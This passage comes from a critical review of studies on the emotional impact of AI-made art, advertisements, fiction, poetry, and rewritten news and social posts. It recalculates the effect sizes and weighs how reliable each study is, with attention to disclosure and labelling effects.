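|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impression | 5.12 | 4.47 | 3.52 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| Appreciation (liking, beauty, "moving" and others) | 5.13 | 4.48 | 3.01 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
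| Artistic quality | 5.72 | 5.02 | 3.75 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Emotions and memories evoked | 3.88 | 3.34 | 1.87 | 0.21 | 0.39 |

For two groups of 46, d equals t × √(1/46 + 1/46), or about 0.209t. The overall effect is 3.52 × 0.209 ≈ 0.73, and calculating it from the averages and standard deviations gives the same answer. The printed values of d can't be right, because they hardly change while t doubles from 1.87 to 3.75. They are close to the standard error of d in a sample of this size (about 0.21), so the article may have printed standard errors instead of effect sizes. The corrected label effect is fairly large rather than small, although with 92 people the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.15.

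Students who thought people had made the pictures rated them as more "moving" (p = 0.002). The evidence that they felt more emotion is weaker. The result was borderline for how far the pictures evoked emotions (p = 0.05) and just short of significance for the combined score for emotions and memories (p = 0.07). The label may well affect opinions more than feelings, but the study was too small to show this. The students also gave one rating for the whole set after seeing it, so they were reporting a remembered feeling and may have adjusted it to fit their opinion of AI.

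The label did not reliably affect pupil size, blinking, how often or how long students' gaze paused, or how widely their eyes moved across a picture. Pupils should have been wider if the human label had made the pictures much more arousing, but a small difference in arousal could have gone undetected. In an unplanned analysis, students seemed to look longer at faces when they believed people had made the pictures. This fits the idea that they were looking for human feeling, but it needs a separate test.

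The earlier studies of the body and brain that Cunningham and colleagues review also had mixed results. In one, the stated source did not affect viewers' heart rate or the electrical activity of their skin, which usually rises with arousal. In another, several brain areas were more active when viewers believed that a person had made the art, regardless of how they rated it. The added activity could reflect interest or thought about the artist as easily as emotion.

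### Music

Well-known examples of AI music are poor tests of whether AI can move listeners, because people did so much of the work. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* (Bianchi, Branchini and colleagues, 2025) describes two examples. For "Beethoven X", musicologists, composers and computer scientists gave an AI all of Beethoven's existing works and his sketches for his unfinished tenth symphony, then used it to complete the piece. For Schubert's unfinished eighth symphony, the composer Lucas Cantor arranged melodies from the technology company Huawei's AI into an orchestral score. A listener moved by either piece may be responding to Beethoven or Schubert, to the living musicians who shaped the result, or to the AI's contribution.

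The picture and advertisement experiments in this section did not test AI-made music, and their results may not apply to it. A familiar song can bring back memories that a newly generated track can't, so comparing AI-made music with well-known human music would measure familiarity as well as the quality of the composition.

### An AI advertisement and its human copy

Video advertisements combine pictures, acting, speech and music, so it is hard to tell which of them produces a feeling. In *Minds Versus Codes*, Shitova, Kabalska and colleagues (2026) tried to vary only how the pictures were made. They invented a careers service called TruePath and used the Hailuo AI video generator to make an advertisement for it. In it, four characters give in to social pressure and then learn to be themselves. University theatre performers re-enacted the AI scenes for the human version, which had the same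 script, slogans and music.

Twenty students took part, ten watching each version. They rated their positive and negative feelings before and after the video, and the researchers recorded their brain activity and eye movements while they watched. The students learned that the AI version was AI-made only in an interview afterwards. Unlike most of the art ratings above, these ratings measured what viewers felt.

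Across both groups, positive feelings rose (p = 0.05) and negative feelings fell (p < 0.001). Neither positive (p = 0.909) nor negative feelings (p = 0.160) differed significantly between the versions. But the improvement might not have come from the advertisements, since no group watched a neutral video and students may have relaxed as they got used to the laboratory.

Shitova and colleagues conclude that AI advertisements match and even outperform human ones in evoking emotion, but ten viewers per version are too few to support that conclusion. With groups of this size, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if d is at least about 1.3, which is very large. For a medium effect (d = 0.5), the chance is less than 20%, and raising it to 80% would take about 64 viewers per version. Even if the two groups had identical averages, the 95% confidence interval for d would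 run from roughly −0.9 to 0.9. The results are therefore compatible with a large advantage for either version, or with no difference.

The brain recordings hint at a difference between the two versions, but not clearly one in the AI version's favour. Software converted the recordings into 0-to-100 scores for six measures, including engagement, excitement and stress, and the article gives each viewer's range. Viewers' highest engagement scores were similar, at 62 to 95 for the AI version and 68 to 95 for the human one. The median viewer's highest excitement score was 27 for the AI version and 13.5 for the human one, and the equivalent stress scores were 67 and 38. If these scores measure what their names suggest, the AI version may have been more arousing without being more pleasant. However, with six measures and so few people, one or two such gaps could easily arise by chance.

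In the interviews, all ten viewers of the human version preferred human-made advertisements and doubted that AI could match their emotional depth. Most viewers of the AI version were surprised by how much it had affected them, and some became more positive about AI. Shitova and colleagues suggest that the AI version's striking visuals moved viewers before they could become sceptical. The study can't test this, because viewers had no label to make them sceptical while they watched. Viewers who had just described being moved may also have been reluctant to retract that description when they learned that the advertisement was AI-made.

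The performers in the human version copied scenes that AI had generated, so the study did not test what a director and actors would have made from the same brief. Both versions used "Arrival of the Birds" by The Cinematic Orchestra, which the researchers chose because it is uplifting. If the music produced most of the emotional response, even very different pictures could have left viewers feeling much the same.

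Ipsos's *AI Ads Are Good Enough* (2026) describes a much larger commercial test, which showed 20 advertisements, half of them AI-made, to 3,000 American consumers. Most consumers could not tell the two kinds apart, but the AI advertisements scored lower on emotional engagement than the human-made ones. They also scored lower on predicted short-term sales, according to Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026).

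The Ipsos study had 3,000 viewers, which makes it much better evidence than the laboratory study, but it tested only ten AI advertisements, and a few weak ones could explain the gap. Ipsos also sells this kind of testing to advertisers, so it has an interest in showing that AI advertisements need to be tested. And a market-research score for "engagement" doesn't necessarily measure a change in how viewers feel.

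### Why disclosure can make an advertisement feel eerie

In two experiments published in the *Journal of Interactive Advertising* in July 2026, Chang-Won Choi and Robert Magee tested how viewers respond when they know that an emotional video advertisement is AI-generated. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Why some AI ads feel creepy while others work* that disclosing the use of AI made the advertisements seem eerier. Viewers who found them eerier felt less intense emotion and had a less favourable attitude to them.

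Choi and Magee explain the eeriness through the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at something that looks almost but not quite human. The idea originally concerned the appearance and movement of robots and other artificial figures, but here information about how a video was made increased the unease. In the University of Mississippi's *Ole Miss Study Explores Why Some AI Ads Fail While Others Succeed* (2026), Magee describes the viewer's thought as "Machines do not feel, but this machine is telling me that it does." This is close to the old objection to AI art, but it concerns what viewers believe, so it can be true even if the video itself can move them.

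The experiments give better evidence that disclosure makes an advertisement seem eerie than that eeriness weakens viewers' emotional response. Researchers can randomly assign who is told that an advertisement is AI-generated, but not who finds it eerie. Viewers who were already unmoved might have called the advertisement eerie to explain their reaction, or a dislike of AI might have affected both ratings. Nordqvist's account gives the direction of the effects but not their size, so it is unclear whether disclosure removes a little of the emotion or most of it.

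In the second experiment, the reaction was weaker when AI suited the advertisement's theme. Viewers were then more likely to accept odd-looking details as part of the creative idea. When AI had no obvious purpose, they were more likely to suspect that the company was saving money. Choi and Magee illustrate the difference with two Coca-Cola campaigns, though their experiments did not compare the two. In 2023, the company invited people to make their own pictures with AI, which gave the technology a clear role. Its 2025 Christmas commercial used AI for animation that people could have made, and many viewers mocked it online.

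The effect of purpose suggests that viewers object to more than AI's lack of feeling, which is the same whether or not AI suits the campaign. Some of the lost emotion seems to come from what viewers think of the company. An advertisement about kindness is less touching if the company seems to have used AI to avoid paying actors and animators. A company could reduce that part of the reaction by giving viewers a good reason for using AI, without changing the video.

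## Stories and poems written by language models

Most research on AI fiction and poetry measures what people think of a text or how absorbing they find it, and very little measures whether reading changes their mood. In an experiment with stories from 2023, readers found ChatGPT's stories slightly less absorbing than students' stories but about as entertaining. In a larger experiment from August 2026, readers found the AI stories more absorbing and rated them higher for quality.

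### How a text can move a reader

Psychologists call a reader's sense of being absorbed in a story transportation. It combines attention to the story, mental images of its events and an emotional response to them. A typical questionnaire item is "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it". Because such items are about the reader's experience rather than the text, transportation is closer to felt emotion than a quality rating is. But a high score doesn't show which emotion the reader felt or whether it was pleasant, since a tragedy can be as absorbing as a comedy.

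Readers may also identify with a character, which means taking on that character's point of view and sharing some of their hopes and fears. Wording can make this easier. Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025), in *I, ChatGPT*, describe several cues that might absorb a reader. Personal pronouns show whose perspective the reader follows. Words for place, time and movement help readers picture the scene, and words for seeing, hearing and touching let them experience it as the character does. Emotion words show what the character feels, and shifts between positive and negative emotion tend to deepen absorption.

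The sentences "The visitor was afraid of the dog" and "I heard its chain drag across the yard, and I stopped" could describe the same moment. The second gives the reader a narrator, a sound and a place without mentioning fear.

### ChatGPT against 100 students

To find out which of these cues differ in machine writing, Appel and colleagues asked 100 students at a German university, all amateur writers, to write a story "as entertaining as possible" in no more than 400 words. The researchers assigned each student a different subject, such as a creative saleswoman, and allowed 50 minutes. The students worked on computers with no internet connection while an experimenter checked that nobody used a chatbot on their phone. In September 2023 the researchers gave the same 100 subjects to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5.

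A program then counted how many words in each story belonged to various categories. In the table, a positive d means the students used more words of that kind.

| Share of all words | Students | ChatGPT | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| All personal pronouns | 11.4% | 8.9% | 0.93 |
| First person singular ("I", "me", "my") | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.93 |
| Place, time and movement | 22.2% | 20.1% | 0.70 |
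| Positive emotion | 3.6% | 5.5% | −1.06 |
| Negative emotion | 1.9% | 2.1% | −0.17 |
| Seeing, hearing and feeling | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.09 |

The last two differences were not significant. ChatGPT's stories were more cheerful than the students' and almost never used "I". They were also shorter, averaging 318 words compared with 406.

Next, 380 German-speaking adults each read one of the 200 stories, chosen at random. The researchers did not mention AI until the end of the questionnaire, so an AI label could not affect the ratings. On a seven-point scale, transportation averaged 4.90 for the students' stories and 4.65 for ChatGPT's, a small difference (d = 0.21, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.41).

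Enjoyment averaged 4.89 for the students' texts and 4.94 for ChatGPT's. Appreciation, which covers whether a text is thought-provoking, averaged 3.59 for both, and novelty was also about equal. For enjoyment, readers reported whether they had fun, while for appreciation and novelty they mostly judged the text itself. None of the scales measured mood or a specific emotion such as sadness.

ChatGPT's stories were less absorbing than the students' but equally enjoyable, even though transportation and enjoyment were strongly correlated (0.70). Given that correlation and the 0.21 gap in transportation, the expected gap in enjoyment was small, at 0.70 × 0.21 ≈ 0.15 standard deviations in the students' favour. The confidence interval for enjoyment runs from 0.24 in ChatGPT's favour to 0.17 in the students' favour, so a gap of 0.15 is still possible. ChatGPT's stories may have been slightly less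 enjoyable, or some other quality may have made up for the lower absorption.

The study's main strength is its large number of stories, since a few unusually good or bad ones can't explain the result. However, the test treated all 380 readers as independent, although about two people read each story. If the responses of people who read the same story were even slightly correlated (0.1), the t statistic would drop from 2.04 to about 1.95, just below the usual threshold for significance. The gap in transportation is therefore small and only borderline significant.

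#### Can pronouns explain the gap?

Appel and colleagues used a mediation analysis to look for the cause of the gap. This method estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, here the share of personal pronouns. The first step estimates how authorship changes the pronouns, and the second estimates how transportation changes with pronouns when authorship stays the same. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect:

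- ChatGPT's stories had 2.55 percentage points fewer pronouns.
- Each extra percentage point of pronouns went with 0.07 points more transportation.
- The indirect effect is −2.55 × 0.07 ≈ −0.18 points.

The total gap was −0.25 points, so the pronouns statistically account for about 70% of it and leave −0.07 points unexplained. Text length, positive emotion words, and words for place and time did not significantly mediate the gap.

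Because the researchers assigned readers to stories at random, the gap in transportation probably comes from the stories and not from differences between the readers. But they did not assign pronouns to stories at random, so the pronouns may not be what absorbs readers. A story full of pronouns may also have a first-person narrator, more dialogue or more of a character's thoughts, and any of these could draw the reader in. Appel and colleagues suggest that the narrator's voice and the use of direct speech may explain the difference in pronouns. A proper test would randomly assign readers to a first-person or third-person version of each story.

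The analysis can't rule out other causes either. The unexplained −0.07 points have a standard error of 0.14, so the true figure could plausibly be from about −0.34 to 0.20. Length is especially hard to separate from authorship because the students' stories were nearly all longer than ChatGPT's. The estimated indirect effect of length was −0.15 points, with a confidence interval (−0.64 to 0.33) wide enough to include the whole gap.

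### Other comparisons of stories

Other experiments from the same period give conflicting results. In an article for The Conversation, Chu and Liu describe asking ChatGPT to write three narratives from descriptions in published studies. More than 2,000 people rated their engagement with stories labeled as written by a human or by AI. In three experiments, people generally found the human-written stories more transporting, whichever label they carried, which agrees with the result from the German students.

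By contrast, Appel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Raffloer and Green in which readers enjoyed AI-written romance and science fiction more than stories by graduate students. In a May 2023 survey of 260 American adults, summarised by the Institute for Public Relations, Rachel Son and colleagues found no difference in emotional engagement between a script written by a human and one written by a bot. Emotional engagement is closer to felt emotion than a quality rating is, but a comparison of two scripts is weak evidence about machine writing in general.

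*Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models* (2024) compared stories by GPT-4 with popular stories by amateurs on Reddit. GPT-4 wrote from the same premises, and its stories scored higher on a scale of psychological depth, which includes empathy and narrative complexity. The scores measure qualities of the stories rather than readers' feelings, so they are not evidence that GPT-4's stories moved people more.

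Readers' beliefs about who wrote a story may affect their absorption more than whether ChatGPT or a student wrote it. Messingschlager and Appel (2022) gave people identical human-written stories and varied only the stated source. The AI label reduced transportation (absorption in the story), and Appel and colleagues put the differences at d = 0.45 and 0.44, about twice the gap between ChatGPT and the students. The label had less effect on science fiction than on stories set in the present. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a large series of experiments in which the label also lowered opinions of creative writing more generally.

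### Stories written for one reader

A language model can write a new story for each reader, which no published author can do. *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency* (Shen, DiPaola and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects empathy. Its experiments used GPT-3.5 in June 2023, so as a measure of how well AI writes, the results are now mainly of historical interest. The findings on tailoring stories to readers and disclosing AI authorship may be less dated.

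The 985 participants first wrote about an emotional or important experience of their own. Each then read two personal stories, one by a person and one by ChatGPT, and rated their empathy for each narrator. Seven questions covered sharing the narrator's feelings, understanding their point of view and identifying with them, so the total score mixes felt emotion with understanding. Participants rated their own mood (valence and arousal) only at the start, so the study can't show whether the stories changed it.

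The human authors were people describing their own lives, not professional writers. A program searched a collection of 1,568 such stories for one that the participant was likely to empathise with. In two of the four studies, the program chose the AI story in the same way, from 1,568 that ChatGPT had written in advance. In the other two, ChatGPT wrote a new story in response to what the participant had just written. Its instructions were to write "a story from your own life" that the participant would empathise with, so it had to make up the experiences it described.

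| AI story | Author named? | Participants | Human story | AI story | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | No | 299 | 4.01 | 3.83 | 0.24 (human higher) |
| Retrieved | Yes | 197 | 4.10 | 3.61 | 0.60 (human higher) |
| Written for the reader | No | 300 | 3.96 | 4.30 | 0.47 (AI higher) |
| Written for the reader | Yes | 189 | 3.93 | 4.02 | About 0.1 (not significant) |

According to the article's abstract, readers empathized more with human stories "in almost all conditions", but the results show this in only two of the four. When readers weren't told who had written the stories, they felt clearly more empathy for the ones ChatGPT wrote for them than for the human ones.

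#### Tailoring or authorship?

ChatGPT wrote its story in response to the reader's own account, which the human author had never seen. The two stories therefore differed both in who wrote them and in whether they were written for that reader, so the AI story's advantage does not show that ChatGPT was better than people at writing touching stories.

The study with retrieved stories helps to separate them. There, a program selected both stories from existing collections, and the AI story scored 0.18 points lower. ChatGPT's stories then scored 0.47 points higher when it wrote them for the reader than when the program retrieved them (4.30 against 3.83). The human stories also scored 0.05 points lower in the study with tailored stories. Together these differences make up the AI advantage:

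−0.18 + 0.47 + 0.05 = 0.34.

By this estimate, the whole advantage came from tailoring, which more than made up for slightly weaker writing. The estimate is rough because the figures come from separate groups of participants. The retrieval program could also have favoured the human side, since it was trained to match stories using human-written examples. The figures include no comparison with people who read the participant's story and then tell one of their own, as a friend might.

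One participant wrote about a pain that doctors eventually traced to spinal cysts, and about the relief of learning that they were "not crazy". The retrieved human story was about back pain that turned out to be kidney stones, and ended with a resolution to eat better and drink more water. In the ChatGPT story, a narrator with chest pain searched for months before a specialist found a rare condition and proved the narrator's instincts right. Both stories are about a medical problem, but only ChatGPT's includes the vindication, which probably mattered most to this participant. The article prints the same ChatGPT text as its example of both a retrieved and a newly written story, so the example shows a close emotional match but not how the two methods differ.

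#### What disclosure changed

When participants knew whether a person or an AI had written each story, the tailored stories lost their advantage. Their average score fell from 4.30 to 4.02, while the score for human stories barely changed. Disclosure also widened the gap for retrieved stories from 0.18 to 0.49 points, mostly because the AI stories scored lower. Learning that nobody lived through the events may matter more for a personal story than for fiction, because the reader has been sympathising with someone who doesn't exist. However, the disclosures were always true, so the study can't show whether a false AI label would reduce empathy for a human story as much.

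Shen and colleagues also asked participants how their empathy would change if an AI had written all the stories, on a scale from 1 (a lot less) to 4 (a lot more). The averages were 1.82 and 1.88 without disclosure, and 2.14 and 2.18 with it. They conclude that transparency makes people more willing to empathise with AI stories. But participants in the disclosure condition already knew that one of their two stories came from ChatGPT, so they had probably already lowered their empathy for it and therefore predicted a smaller further drop. Their actual empathy for the AI stories was lower with disclosure, and that is stronger evidence than their predictions.

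### Imitations of famous poets

In 2024, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh compared poems by ten well-known English-language poets, including Shakespeare, with poems that ChatGPT 3.5 wrote in their styles. Creamer's *AI Poetry Rated Better Than Poems Written By Humans* also lists Geoffrey Chaucer, Emily Dickinson, T. S. Eliot, Sylvia Plath and the contemporary poet Dorothea Lasky among the ten. The readers, who were not poetry experts, preferred the AI poems and were more likely to think that a person had written an AI poem than a genuine one.

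In the second experiment, 696 people rated the poems on qualities such as rhythm and beauty. These ratings measure what readers thought of the poems, so higher scores for the AI poems don't show that readers felt more while reading them.

This comparison was more favorable to the AI than the haiku experiment described earlier, in which the researchers deliberately kept the AI-based texts flat. The human poets were also far more accomplished than the students in the German study, but a famous poet's work doesn't necessarily appeal to a casual reader. Chaucer wrote in fourteenth-century English and Eliot's poems are full of allusions, whereas a chatbot can imitate a poet's style and leave out most of the difficulty. The result suggests that non-experts find such imitations more appealing on a first reading. It doesn't show how they would respond after rereading the poems or learning more about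 them.

### Six stories and 1,682 readers

The most recent large comparison is *Bot or not*, which Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University published in *Judgment and Decision Making* in August 2026. As MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes the design, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three written by people and three generated by ChatGPT on comparable themes. The researchers labeled each story as written by a person or by an AI, sometimes falsely, so that they could separate the effect of the writing from the effect of the label.

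Readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% more engaging, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers'* (2026). The quality rating evaluates the material, while the engagement rating measures how absorbing the story was, which is closer to transportation. Neither shows whether readers felt happier or sadder.

A percentage also doesn't show how large a difference is relative to the spread of ratings. If quality ratings averaged 5 on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.3, a 6% increase would be 0.3 points, or d ≈ 0.23. That would be a small effect, about the size of the students' advantage over ChatGPT in the German study but in the opposite direction.

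#### The effect of the label

Readers gave a story higher ratings when they thought a person had written it. Il Foglio puts this increase at 3%, about half the effect of the writing itself. According to dpa's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), the publisher, Cambridge University Press, emphasised that AI stories labelled as human-written got the highest ratings. The separate advantages of AI writing and a human label would add up to this result without any special effect from the deception.

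For example, suppose human stories have an average quality rating of 100 and AI stories 106, and a human label adds 3 points to either kind compared with an AI label. Human stories would then score 98.5 with an AI label and 101.5 with a human label, while AI stories would score 104.5 and 107.5. AI stories falsely labeled as human would score highest, but accurately labeled AI stories would still beat accurately labeled human stories by 3 points. If the effects do add in this way, disclosure would halve the AI's advantage in quality ratings.

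Another 905 people read both human and AI stories and guessed which were which. Overall, they did no better than chance, with 39% correct in one test and 52% in the other. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI did better, but those who considered themselves knowledgeable about literature did not. Holloway, in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, takes this as a sign that there are noticeable differences between the two kinds of story, but that a literary background doesn't help people notice them.

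#### Why readers preferred the AI versions

Weisberg suggests that AI writing is clearer, more direct and easier to process. The AI stories usually stated their themes openly, while the human ones left readers to infer them from what the characters said and did. Clarity could raise ratings for quality and absorption in a survey, where people read a story once and have little reason to puzzle over it. It may not also produce stronger feelings, since part of a story's emotional effect can come from working out what a character has left unsaid.

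Such differences go beyond word counts. If an AI story explains its own theme, for example, changing its pronouns will not remove the explanation. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) examines whether narrative choices alone can distinguish AI fiction from human fiction, without clues from vocabulary or sentence structure.

About 280 people read each of the six Villanova stories, so the average opinion of each story is fairly precise. But there were only three stories of each kind, so one weak human story could account for much of the AI's lead. The German study had 100 stories of each kind, so any one story mattered much less, but only about two people read each. ChatGPT's stories were less absorbing than the human ones in the German study and more absorbing in the newer Villanova study. This could be because ChatGPT has improved greatly since 2023, but the studies also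 differed in language, authors and questions. ChatGPT also didn't have to come up with a promising idea by itself in the Villanova study, because its three stories were versions of the human ones.

An informal test by the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence compared AI with stronger human writers, using stories by published fantasy authors. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that 964 people voted on eight stories without knowing which were AI-made. They judged the origin of three correctly and three wrongly, and were split on the other two. The AI stories had the higher average rating, and one of them came first. The voters chose to take part and knew they were looking for AI, so they were not typical readers, and eight stories are too few to rank AI against professional authors in general. But the result makes it harder to attribute the AI's success to amateur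 competition.

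## Emotional tone in machine-written news and social posts

Language models tend to make a text less emotional when they rephrase it, but this doesn't necessarily make readers feel calmer. When models rewrote a news article in emotional language, readers reported more disgust and anxiety than readers of the original. Readers of neutral rewrites did not reliably differ from either group. Personal posts seemed much less genuine after a model had rewritten them many times, and readers felt somewhat less connected to the author.

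### What models do to tone

In a study published in February 2025, Yifei Wang and three colleagues had language models rephrase 50,000 tweets about climate change, then used standard software to score the emotional tone of both versions. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Writing Tools Quietly Neutralize Human Emotions*, strongly positive and strongly negative tweets both became more neutral, as did Amazon reviews. More advanced models also made the text more neutral, even when instructed to keep the original tone. The article does not give the size of the shift.

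Generated news shows a similar but small difference. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2024) compared the opening paragraphs of 13,371 New York Times articles with versions written by six early models. Each model was given the headline and the paragraph's first three words, and wrote the rest. A program then labelled the main emotion in each paragraph. It found fear in 10.8% of the journalists' paragraphs and in 8.3% to 9.3% of the models', depending on the model. It found anger in 8.0% of the journalists' paragraphs and in 6.1% to 7.7% of the models'. Joy and sadness were slightly more common in the models' paragraphs.

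The gap in fear between the journalists' articles and the models' is at most about 2.5 articles in 100, and it may not come from the models' style. The journalists knew what had happened, while the models had to guess from a headline, so the models may have left out frightening details because they had none. The training that turns a language model into a polite chatbot can't explain the gap, because none of the six models had been through it.

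*Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025) surveyed 44 studies. Those that measured tone consistently found machine text more neutral than human text, but their results differed on whether it was more positive or more negative. One exception is a 2023 study by Markowitz and colleagues, which found that AI-generated hotel reviews were more emotional than human ones. The task may explain this, since a model that rephrases a tweet starts with a real person's tone, whereas a model that invents a hotel review imitates a genre full of delight and outrage.

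Most of this evidence is dated, since 25 of the 44 studies used GPT-3.5. But tone is still a weak point of AI writing in newer studies. *AI-generated language remains systematically distinguishable from human communication* reports that software could pick out AI-written replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit with 70% to 80% accuracy. Emotional language remained the clearest sign of AI writing, even after the researchers adjusted the models to sound more human.

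All these studies measured only the text, not readers' reactions to it. Suppose a model rewrites "I'm furious that they've shut our clinic" as "The closure of our clinic is disappointing." Software would score the second sentence as milder, but a neighbour who depends on the clinic might be just as angry after reading either, because the news itself upsets her.

### News rewritten as neutral or extreme

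In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) measured readers' emotions directly. They had GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 rewrite a real article about American emergency managers who no longer count on help from FEMA, the federal disaster agency. The rewrites used either strictly neutral or emotionally intense language, and each tone had a one-sided version and a balanced version with at least two points of view. Three political scientists checked that the rewrites had the intended tone and kept the facts.

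A different group of 45 American readers read each of the four AI-rewritten versions, and another 45 read the original. They rated six emotions from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings before the researchers revealed that AI had rewritten the article. The ratings changed little afterward.

| Emotion | Original | Neutral, balanced | Neutral, one-sided | Extreme, balanced | Extreme, one-sided |
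|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.93 | 3.02 | 3.24 | 3.51 | 3.18 |
| Disgust | 2.62 | 3.07 | 2.80 | 3.36 | 3.36 |
| Resentment | 2.89 | 3.18 | 3.13 | 3.31 | 3.31 |
| Anxiety | 2.84 | 3.07 | 3.20 | 3.40 | 3.53 |
| Surprise | 3.73 | 3.56 | 3.56 | 3.82 | 3.02 |
| Happiness | 3.47 | 3.58 | 3.47 | 3.58 | 2.87 |

The paper's abstract and introduction contradict each other about these results. According to the abstract, extreme tone heightened negative emotions and lowered trust, but the introduction reports that tone produced "minimal changes" and that balance had more influence on how biased an article seemed.

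The emotion scores partly support the abstract. Both extreme versions produced significantly more disgust than the original, and the extreme one-sided version also produced more anxiety and less surprise. The five groups did not differ significantly in anger, resentment or happiness.

The scores don't fit either of the other claims. Before readers knew about the AI, trust averaged 5.43 out of 7 for the extreme versions and 5.24 for the neutral ones, which is the opposite of what the abstract says. Tone seems to have affected perceived bias slightly (an average of 5.26 for extreme tone and 4.91 for neutral), and balance hardly at all (5.08 for balanced articles and 5.09 for one-sided ones).

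#### Separating tone from rewriting

All the significant differences in negative emotion are between an extreme rewrite and the original, so they reflect both tone and everything else the models changed, such as which quotations they kept. Comparing extreme rewrites with neutral ones isolates the effect of tone better.

The original scored an average of 2.82 across anger, disgust, resentment and anxiety, compared with 3.09 for the neutral rewrites and 3.37 for the extreme rewrites. The increase in negative emotion was about half as large for the neutral rewrites as for the extreme ones, although none of the differences between the neutral rewrites and the original was significant.

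For disgust, the extreme versions averaged 3.36 and the neutral ones 2.94, a difference of about 0.43. The article doesn't give standard deviations for these scores, but the published test statistic (F = 3.23) and the five averages imply one of about 1.24. That gives

d = 0.43 / 1.24 ≈ 0.34.

With 90 readers in each group, t is about 2.3 for disgust. This would be significant if disgust were the only emotion tested, but not after correcting for six tests. For anxiety, d is about 0.29 and t is about 1.9. Extreme tone probably increased disgust, and perhaps anxiety, by a small amount.

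Another reason for caution is that the study used only one article. It also seems to have recruited its groups in separate batches, so some differences between them may come from who was online at the time. Some of the readers, who were paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, may not have been paying attention. Khatiwada and colleagues rejected 115 of 225 sets of written answers for faults such as being off topic, copied or AI-generated, but kept the same people's ratings. Readers of the original article reported more happiness than anger, which is odd for a piece about disasters and missing federal help. Careless answers usually make real differences look smaller, so the effect of tone on attentive readers could be larger.

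Still, the neutral rewrites are the closest thing here to a test of whether flattening an article's emotional tone calms readers. People who read the flattened article reported slightly more negative emotion than those who read the original.

### Posts after a hundred rewrites

Flattening emotional tone may do more damage to personal posts than to news, because news is mostly about events while a personal post is about its author's feelings. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tested this with a version of the telephone game. They gave a text to Gemini 3.0 Flash and asked it to share "the important parts" with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model received only that output and the same instruction, and so on for 100 steps. Finally, the model rewrote the text for a human reader.

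Strong emotion faded mostly within the first ten steps. The most intense of five posts about a career change fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale of emotional intensity. In a separate test, a language model classified each post by its main emotion. After 100 steps, 96% of anxious posts and 94% of angry posts still received the same label, but only 4% of disgusted posts did. Most of the disgusted posts were now classified as hopeful.

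The final rewrite, which was for human readers, changed anxious posts more than the 100 rewrites for machines before it. The share that the judge still labelled anxious fell from 96% to 27%, and it labelled most of the others hopeful. The share of angry posts still labelled angry fell from 94% to 59%. This matters for ordinary use because someone who asks a chatbot to polish a post is also asking for a single rewrite for human readers. But the judge was a language model too, and people might have recognised more of the anxiety.

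#### How readers responded

About 200 people then read two personal posts, one mildly and one strongly emotional. Some read the originals and others read the versions from the end of the chain. They rated each statement from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Mild: original | Mild: rewritten | Strong: original | Strong: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feels genuine | 5.25 | 3.72 | 6.02 | 4.74 |
| Feel connected to the author | 3.22 | 2.55 | 4.01 | 3.38 |
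| Understand the author's feelings | 4.57 | 3.35 | 5.14 | 4.57 |
| Want to offer support | 3.54 | 3.10 | 4.15 | 3.59 |
| Will stick with me | 2.86 | 2.42 | 3.98 | 2.74 |
| Would like or react | 4.03 | 2.99 | 4.40 | 3.27 |
| Would share | 2.20 | 2.80 | 2.54 | 2.53 |

Perceived genuineness fell the most, with a d of 0.97 for the mild post and 0.87 for the strong one. These are large effects, but genuineness is a judgment about the post. The effect on feeling connected to the author, which is closer to felt emotion, was smaller. For the strong post, the published p-value of 0.01 implies a d of just under 0.4 if about 100 people saw each version.

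The strong post's memorability score fell by 1.24 points, compared with 0.45 for the mild post, and ended slightly below the score of the mild original. Readers rated the posts immediately after reading them, so the ratings measure how long people expected to remember a post rather than how long they did.

The experiment does not show that AI is worse than people at preserving emotional tone. The model was asked for the important parts, so it was summarising, and a person who summarises a friend's excited post also drops most of the excitement. In another of the studies, a 195-word news article shrank to about 50 words along the chain. To separate the effect of AI from the effect of shortening, researchers would need a chain of people doing the same task, or human summaries of the same length. Readers also saw only two posts, so the exact figures may not apply to other posts.

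### When feelings and opinions change separately

An article can make readers feel worse without changing their minds. In the FEMA experiment, readers felt more disgust at the extreme versions but trusted the article about as much. A researcher would have missed the effect of tone by measuring only trust, and might have wrongly inferred a loss of trust from the disgust ratings alone.

Rewriting a text can also change readers' opinions of it without changing their opinions of its subject. Ghafouri and Ferrara put a text about whether a university should host a controversial speaker through the same chain of rewrites. Readers' agreement that it presented both sides fairly fell from 6.46 to 4.46 out of 7. Their support for hosting the speaker did not differ significantly between the original (4.84) and the rewritten text (4.71), but they became less confident in their own position.

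The pattern was similar for a cautiously worded text about artificial sweeteners. Readers found the rewritten version more credible and convincing, but were no more willing to use sweeteners.

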